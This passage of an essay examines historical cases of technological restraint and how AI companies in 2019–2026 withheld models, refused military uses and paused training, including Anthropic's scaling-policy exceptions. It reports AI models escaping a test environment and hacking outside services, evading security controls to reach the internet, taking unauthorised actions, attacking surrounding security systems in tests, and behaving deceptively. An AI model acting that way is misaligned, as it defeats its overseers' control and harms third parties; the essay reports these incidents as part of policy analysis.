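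One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they didn't work or weren't profitable. It is hard to think of a military task that needed Teller's bomb. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, which looks more like disappointment than caution. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries' limited range is a simpler explanation.

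Other delays on the list came from mistakes. For centuries, people in England didn't pursue mechanised sawmills because many wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

The objection weakens Maas's case but doesn't refute it. If half of the 40 dropped technologies in the example were useless, then excluding them, people dropped 20 of 80 tempting technologies, or 25%, which is still far more than the 7% in the record. About nine in ten of the dropped technologies would have to be useless for the 7% figure to be right.

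A historian could test whether a technology was useless by checking whether a rival built it and found it valuable. But this test excludes the cases in which restraint worked best, because everyone held back. Records of what officials thought at the time, such as the minutes of Nixon's advisers, are better evidence, though few dropped projects are so fully documented.

Even the genuine cases may be weak evidence about AI. Maas thinks unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing during that time, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He finds these features weaker or missing in AI.

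### Does everything get built in the end?

A long list of unbuilt technologies is less encouraging if people only ever postpone building them. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that a possible technology could provide. For example, Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with airscrews, and helicopters appeared a few centuries later. Charles Babbage imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

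These examples are also selected by outcome, because they are ideas that people eventually built. No list of unbuilt technologies could refute the conjecture either, since any of them might still be built later.

The conjecture also leaves open when a technology will be built, and the timing can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have been developed before long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. If a safeguard might arrive first, delaying a dangerous technology is worthwhile even if somebody is certain to build it eventually. The conjecture therefore supports race logic only if the delay has no value.

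Sandberg finds that no ban has been completely effective. Bans have worked best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. He also doubts some of the most famous examples. There is little evidence of a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, which writers often say lasted three centuries, and the story may have been a European way of explaining why the empire seemed backward. One of Maas's examples, a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, deserves the same scrutiny.

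### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts avoids some of these problems by looking only for technologies that somebody might have expected to gain a lot from. Its researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then investigate a promising one. This is a sensible way to find out whether people ever resist large temptations, but it can't show how often they do.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 plausible cases of resisted temptation, in addition to the three AI Impacts has investigated, which are geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials. One of the 11 is chlorofluorocarbons from 1985 onwards, but DuPont had good reason to expect to profit from the substitutes, so further research could shorten the list.

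AI Impacts found that social norms could be a strong deterrent in the cases it investigated, especially when regulators enforced them. A small scientific community could have great influence early on. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Limiting the use of a technology also slowed its improvement. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as countries built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition raised costs and gave engineers fewer chances to learn.

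Nuclear power is the most informative of the three cases because countries made different choices about it, so comparing them can separate the effects of local politics from the merits of the technology. No such comparison is possible for geoengineering, since nobody has deployed it to cool the planet. AI Impacts suggests that global warming is not yet damaging enough to make the lack of deployment surprising. If so, governments may not have been strongly tempted to use it.

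### Abandoned AI projects

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for AI systems that organisations had abandoned. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for responses such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". They found 143 possible cases, of which 91 were in fact abandoned AI systems.

That is under 5% of the database, which can't show what share of all AI projects developers drop. The database collects systems that have caused controversy, and organisations had already put 85% of the 91 into use. It probably misses prototypes that were cancelled quietly, because the companies had little reason to tell anyone.

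Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed people who work on AI, and collected 12 more abandoned projects. The reasons were very different.

| Reason that contributed to abandonment | Incident database | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 of 91 | 3 of 12 |
| Problems with data, models or other development work | About a quarter of 91 | 11 of 12 |

A researcher would conclude that AI projects stop for ethical reasons if they had only the database, or because of technical trouble if they had only the survey. The survey was tiny and its respondents were volunteers, so it doesn't settle the matter, but the difference shows how much the apparent motive for restraint can depend on the source. Even a single case can suggest different motives. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for producing misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned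 only the cost of maintaining it.

The respondents also described five projects they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. Three of these had technical problems too, so such problems don't always stop a project. Geddes's method requires this kind of comparison, though five cases are far too few for a firm conclusion.

Many of the cases that Chappidi and Singh excluded only looked like abandonment. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest of the system. Leaving such cases out makes sense in a study of abandonment, but anyone who used the remaining 91 to judge how well halts last would be looking mainly at halts that had lasted.

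None of the study's six categories of reasons concerns what competitors would do, so the study offers little evidence about race logic. But three of the surveyed teams found it cheaper or easier to have someone else develop the system. If a supplier then provided much the same system, dropping the project may have prevented very little harm.

### Starting with a fixed list

Researchers can avoid selecting by outcome if they choose which actors to study before looking at what happened to them. Nuclear weapons suit this approach because they are hard to build in complete secrecy. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists every state known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme.

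| Starting point | States | Acquired weapons | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored the possibility | 31 | 10 | 21 (68%) |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 10 | 7 (41%) |

Although most states that explored nuclear weapons never got them, most of those that launched a programme did. Maas's point that states abandoned the majority of nuclear programmes "undertaken or considered" therefore depends on counting states that only considered one. The exact numbers also depend on judgement, and another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launched programmes instead of 17.

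Definitions can exclude famous cases of restraint from the record. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which uses Bleek's list, does not count Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as having possessed nuclear weapons, because they never had operational control of the weapons the Soviet Union left behind. Under that definition, none of the three gave up a nuclear arsenal.

A state that failed to get the bomb did not necessarily restrain itself. Iraq's nuclear programme ended under United Nations supervision after the country lost a war, and Libya gave up its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Researchers therefore need to record separately why a state went without the bomb, what it gave up by doing so, and how its rivals responded. Monteiro and Debs (2014) do part of this in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, where they identify each state's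 adversaries and judge whether any nuclear power would have sided with the state or with its adversaries.

Studying states that carried on as well as those that stopped can reveal patterns that success stories alone would not. A statistical study of nuclear programmes, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that states with more of the necessary technology were more likely to seek nuclear weapons but also more likely to give up a programme, because they could restart it more cheaply. This explanation fits General Wheeler's worry in 1969 that rebuilding a germ arsenal would take years. The study also found that international rules against nuclear weapons discourage states from starting a programme but make those that have one less likely to stop. This may be because only the most determined states start a programme despite the rules.

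Biological weapons programmes are harder to count because much of the evidence consists of accusations. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, checked an earlier list of chemical and biological programmes by the political scientists Horowitz and Narang and found it roughly twice as long as it should be. Writers had repeated one another's allegations until the claims looked like established facts.

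A state falsely accused of having a weapons programme can later be miscounted as having given one up. Poor Toulabi removed 20 countries from the list of those that had sought chemical weapons. Horowitz and Narang had recorded 14 of those countries' programmes as ending before 2000, so a count of abandoned programmes based on their data would have included 14 that never existed.

Poor Toulabi's own list contains 11 states that sought or possessed biological weapons after 1945, with China's status unknown.

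| State | Programme ended | Main reasons | Had nuclear weapons then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1956 | Budget and defence priorities | Yes |
| France | 1967 | Budget and defence priorities | Yes |
| Canada | 1969 | Defence priorities and the American renunciation | No |
| United States | 1969–72 | Reliance on nuclear weapons, public opinion and a possible treaty | Yes |
| Rhodesia | 1979 | The approach of majority rule | No |
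| Iraq | 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War | No |
| South Africa | 1993 | The approach of majority rule | No |
| Russia, Israel and North Korea | Not by 2010 | | Yes |
| Egypt | Not by 2010 | | No |

Seven of the 11 states gave up biological weapons, which is more than one would expect in an arms race. But Iraq stopped because it had lost a war, and the white governments of Rhodesia and South Africa didn't want their successors to inherit the weapons. That leaves four states that stopped while the Soviet Union was free to continue. It isn't clear that any of them thought it was giving up much.

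The list also casts doubt on the idea, suggested by Nixon's decision, that states stop when they have a good fallback such as nuclear weapons. Three of the seven states that stopped had nuclear weapons, but so did three of the four that didn't. A fallback may have made it easier for the United States to stop, but it wasn't enough to make the Soviet Union stop. The comparison is rough, because Canada could rely on American nuclear weapons and the evidence on the continuing programmes is thin.

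Even a complete list can mislead if researchers use it to answer the wrong question. Horowitz and Narang found that states with nuclear weapons almost never began to seek chemical ones, and concluded that nuclear weapons had satisfied the demand. Poor Toulabi points out that, in their data, every nuclear-armed state already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, so these states could hardly have begun to seek them afterwards.

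Rivals' responses are the most discouraging part of the biological weapons list. The Soviet Union kept its programme after Britain, France, Canada and the United States had given up theirs. Canada did follow the American example, but it was an ally whose research was closely tied to the American programme. The four cases are not independent tests of whether a rival will follow, because the four countries were on the same side in the Cold War and every case depends on the choices of one secretive government in Moscow.

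## What has happened when AI companies held back?

Since 2019, AI companies have delayed releasing models, limited them to selected customers and refused to sell them for certain purposes, but they have usually kept developing the technology. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, did not begin to interrupt training until 2026.

| When | What the company held back | What rivals did |
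|---|---|---|
| February–November 2019 | OpenAI published only smaller versions of GPT-2 | Two graduates published a copy in August |
| 2020–March 2023 | Google kept its chatbots from the general public | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| June 2020 onwards | IBM left general facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft refused to supply American police | Specialist firms kept supplying the police |
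| Spring 2022–March 2023 | Anthropic kept its chatbot Claude for research | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| February 2026 onwards | Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude | OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | OpenAI had a model with possibly "critical" hacking skills by August |
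| July–August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training | Neither stopped the rest of its work |
| September–November 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic postponed training its next model | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

### Before ChatGPT

GPT-2 was a program that could continue a piece of text fluently enough to write plausible fake news. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce spam, impersonate others or spread false stories. The company released larger versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse.

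Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his own copy of OpenAI's model, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

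The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave OpenAI nine months to study the risks, but two people with modest resources were able to undo most of its practical effect within six months. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell at the time and kept training bigger models. It published the far larger GPT-3 in May 2020.

Google and Anthropic gave up more by keeping their chatbots private. Google described the chatbot Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but held them back because it worried that they would give false or offensive answers. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in frustration to start their own chatbot company. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and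 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported the following February that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Anthropic was holding back a chatbot, but this could hardly have reassured them. Anthropic hadn't announced its restraint, and outsiders can't easily tell a company that is holding back a chatbot from one that is about to launch it.

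ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by January 2023. Google and Anthropic both opened their chatbots to customers that March. Anthropic had therefore held back for perhaps half a year while it was ahead, then spent several months catching up. If it had hoped to postpone a commercial race, it could have done so by half a year at most.

How much the delay hurt Google is harder to judge. Its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on one day in February 2023, when investors reacted to a factual error in an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard. That loss is evidence of harm from rushing rather than from waiting. Google also had business reasons to be cautious, since it had a reputation to protect and earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might replace.

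Anthropic probably lost the chance to become the company most people associate with chatbots, but the loss wasn't permanent. By September 2026, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Two months later it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But survivorship bias applies here too, because a less successful company might have waited in 2022, run out of money and gone unrecorded.

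### Releasing the most capable models late

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice was less clear.

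Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. It still considered Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too dangerous for public release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The US government restricted Fable 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. After examining a demonstration, Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

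Anthropic couldn't have kept these abilities from spreading for long. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking skills in its next model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI uses that term for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Still, a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

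OpenAI slowed Astra's development for a few weeks while it tightened security, then released the model on 3 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of whether models would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned hacking exercise. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI attributed the improvement to several long-running projects, so the delay can explain at most part of it.

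OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

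OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked the new Astra second to Fable. OpenAI may have lost some customers during the wait. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so shelving it could have made sense even for a company that cared only about sales.

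### Refusing the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies pulled back from facial recognition within four days. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later, Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition software for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

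The three companies were minor suppliers. Microsoft said it wasn't selling to American police, and IBM reportedly earned little from facial recognition. The police already relied on specialist companies. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, after a false match by software from DataWorks Plus, a contractor that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Another specialist, Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police.

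Rivals therefore probably replaced nearly all of what the companies withheld, although that was not much. The companies seemed to influence one another, but they were also responding to the same protests. Amazon made its ban indefinite in 2021. IBM's position was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric system, including facial matching, for the British government.

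### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of Claude was much more expensive, mainly because of its own government's reaction. The facts come largely from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

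Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Anthropic's terms still allowed other military work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree and threatened to label it a risk to the military's supply chain if it didn't. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th.

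The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei wrote to his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

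Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

| Court | Law at issue | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin found the label and the wider bans unlawful |
| Federal appeals court in Washington | A 2018 supply-chain security law | On 25 September 2026 the judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by 2–1 |

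Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, a Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Other agencies kept discussing how to use Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The majority in Washington disagreed and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). The decision covers military systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thought on 20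 November that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The agreement Anthropic lost turned out to be small for the company, worth at most about a quarter of one percent of what it raised in November. But Amodei couldn't have known that in February, when Hegseth was threatening to cut the company off from every business that worked with the military. Lin's order describes the government's actions as a threat to cripple Anthropic. Judged by what it risked when it refused, Anthropic made a larger sacrifice than IBM or Amazon did.

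It is much less certain that the refusal prevented any harm. The Pentagon quickly found another supplier, and outsiders can't easily tell how it uses AI. Anthropic couldn't tell either, because its limits existed only in the contract and it couldn't monitor the military's use of Claude. If OpenAI's models are no more reliable and the Pentagon uses them for the same purposes, the refusal prevented none of the harm Anthropic hoped to avoid.

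Anthropic was in much greater danger from its customer, the Pentagon, than from OpenAI's gain, although the usual argument against restraint is that rivals will take the business. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, other companies may decide that setting such limits is too risky, so Anthropic's example, which was meant to encourage restraint, could discourage it.

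### Has any developer stopped improving its models?

A company that withholds a model can still train a better one, so stopping training is a more direct test of the idea that competition rules out restraint. No frontier developer has stopped all of that work while its rivals continued, but OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of it in 2026.

In July some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

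OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days earlier, Anthropic had said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if its safeguards were followed. OpenAI was stopping some of its most important work while its closest rival appeared to be continuing.

Anthropic had stopped some work too. At the end of August it disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training had resumed by then, but some remained on hold until staff could review it or install better monitoring.

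The two companies seem to have paused in response to their own accidents rather than to each other. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter. But Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that next time the companies should act before anything goes wrong, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

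Anthropic's latest delay comes closer to what Roon wanted. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no accident had prompted the delay.

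He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The real loss may be smaller, since researchers can improve the model's design while they wait and perhaps shorten the later stages of training.

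Amodei also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to help develop more capable ones. This would only slightly slow the cycle in which AI systems speed up the creation of their successors. During the wait, the company will keep selling its existing models and doing other research. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

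The pretraining delay is the best example so far of a frontier developer giving up capability work on its own initiative. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies had not promised to do the same when it began. On the day Amodei announced it, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards for companies and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. That was a friendly response, but OpenAI did not match the delay.

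### Sacrifice or publicity?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of these announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars when they disclosed their summer pauses. Nolan writes that they seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing enough to lose customers. Gizmodo, more harshly, wrote that such statements let the companies pose as champions of safety without doing much.

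Karpf makes a more specific objection. In September, Amodei called for slower AI development across the industry while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing its share sale. Rules that slow everyone could help the leader keep its lead, so calling for them is not much of a sacrifice. This is a fair criticism of the September essay, but it doesn't explain the November delay, because a purely selfish leader would have kept training until it got the rules rather than give rivals a chance to catch up.

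A shortage of computing capacity gave OpenAI another motive to slow down in September, but it can't account for the pause in the summer. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September the company was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that needs its chips to serve customers gives up less by training more slowly. The shortage came from heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI didn't release until September.

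Keeping employees may be a better commercial explanation for the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. He still considered it a legitimate safety effort. The two motives are compatible, since researchers who fear an accident are more likely to stay if their employer tries to prevent one.

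There is also some evidence that companies gave something up by holding back. OpenAI said that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring systems use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Both companies would have preferred to spend these resources on products if they had not cared about safety or reputation.

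Anthropic's quietness about its summer pause also counts against the view that the pause was only a publicity move. A company seeking publicity would probably have announced the pause in mid-August, when OpenAI was about to get the credit. Instead, Anthropic was defending its decision not to stop. This still doesn't reflect well on Anthropic, because anyone who relied on its public statements in August would have been misled about what it was doing.

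The Pentagon dispute provides the best evidence of sacrifice because government documents record the threats and bans, so the evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. The company could have avoided both by accepting the words "all lawful" in a contract. Pentagon officials accused it of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Anthropic did publicise its position, but few companies would choose to be barred from government work for the publicity.

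Training delays are much harder to verify, because outsiders can see when a model comes out but not when its developer was ready to start training it. If Anthropic's chips, data or design wouldn't have been ready until January, the six-week delay didn't set it back. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding as it goes along. For now, a rival deciding whether to follow Anthropic has to guess how much Anthropic has given up.

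## Why do AI companies now make their promises to stop depend on rivals?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It then replaced that promise with commitments that apply only if rivals are behind or take comparable precautions. In November 2026, it voluntarily postponed training its next model.

### The promise and its exceptions

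In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety work couldn't keep up, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy paired dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, with safeguards that Anthropic had to have ready first.

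Anthropic's promise always had an exception for rivals' conduct, though at first only in extreme circumstances. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, describe how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the American government to regulate.

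Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that paused on this evidence would have struggled to persuade others to join it.

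Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might not be able to build the later safeguards alone. Anthropic had introduced protections against amateur weapon-makers in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Stopping the most capable state hackers is much harder, and a RAND Corporation report called that level of security "currently not possible".

### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

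Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It added that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. A pause would leave the world less safe only if rivals added more harm than Anthropic avoided, that is, if the replacement rate were above one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a weaker claim when he defended the change. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he described a situation in which others go ahead and Anthropic is "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem" by continuing. That claim requires a replacement rate of only one, at which a pause would be useless but not harmful. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it doesn't estimate the replacement rate.

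How much a pause achieves probably depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one badly protected model. If a rival already offers one as capable as Claude, withholding Claude prevents very little, much as CVS prevented little smoking by ending cigarette sales when the shop next door still sold them. But if Claude is well ahead, that person can't get the same help elsewhere until a rival catches up.

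Accidents are different, because one company's models can escape control whether or not another's do. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to about 4%. The risk from each of the other two would have to rise from 2% to about 3% to cancel the benefit.

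These numbers are invented, but they show how large an assumption about accidents Anthropic's argument requires. Rivals might become that much more dangerous if they hired its researchers, rented its chips and used its customers' money to train faster. They might also neglect safety to take the lead, as the second team does in *Racing to the Precipice*. But a rival that no longer has Anthropic close behind it could also be more careful without losing its lead.

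The point about safety research is reasonable for a long pause. A company that stops training can still study its existing models, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, but after a year or two it would have less money and outdated models. It would lose little over a few weeks. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong against a long pause by a company level with careless rivals, but weak against a short pause by a company that is ahead.

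Anthropic's experience also suggests that rivals respond to what it does. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing, so this is only modest evidence that rivals would follow a pause.

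### When Anthropic still has to wait

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic has obligations that depend on what its competitors are doing. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

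| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic must do | When the duty to delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed | When it can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
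| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay as needed | When it has matched them, as far as it can tell |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic need not delay |

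When Anthropic is ahead, delaying shrinks the lead that obliges it to delay. Suppose it is six months ahead, needs nine months to make its safety argument, and counts any lead over two months as significant. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, its duty to delay ends after four months, with more than half the safety work still to do.

A single careless competitor can cancel the second duty. Even if every company adopted the same rule, none would have to be careful first. They could all take strong precautions or all take weak ones without breaking the rule, which is the problem in a stag hunt. The temptation to race is greatest when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, but Appendix A does not require it to wait in that case.

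Anthropic judges for itself whether any of these situations has arisen. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its "best judgment". Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, interprets the policy, and the officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for Anthropic to go ahead. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies would create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Anthropic must then explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation.

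Outside experts must review the assessment only if the trust asks for a review, or if the assessment covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

The definition of "highly capable" is also open to dispute. In July Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't meet the test for faster progress if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. But the company could become heavily dependent on AI for its research without triggering either duty to delay.

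In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought appropriate. By July it had gone slightly further, writing that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Its pause that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions, was such a case, since accidents are not among the three triggers.

### OpenAI's exception

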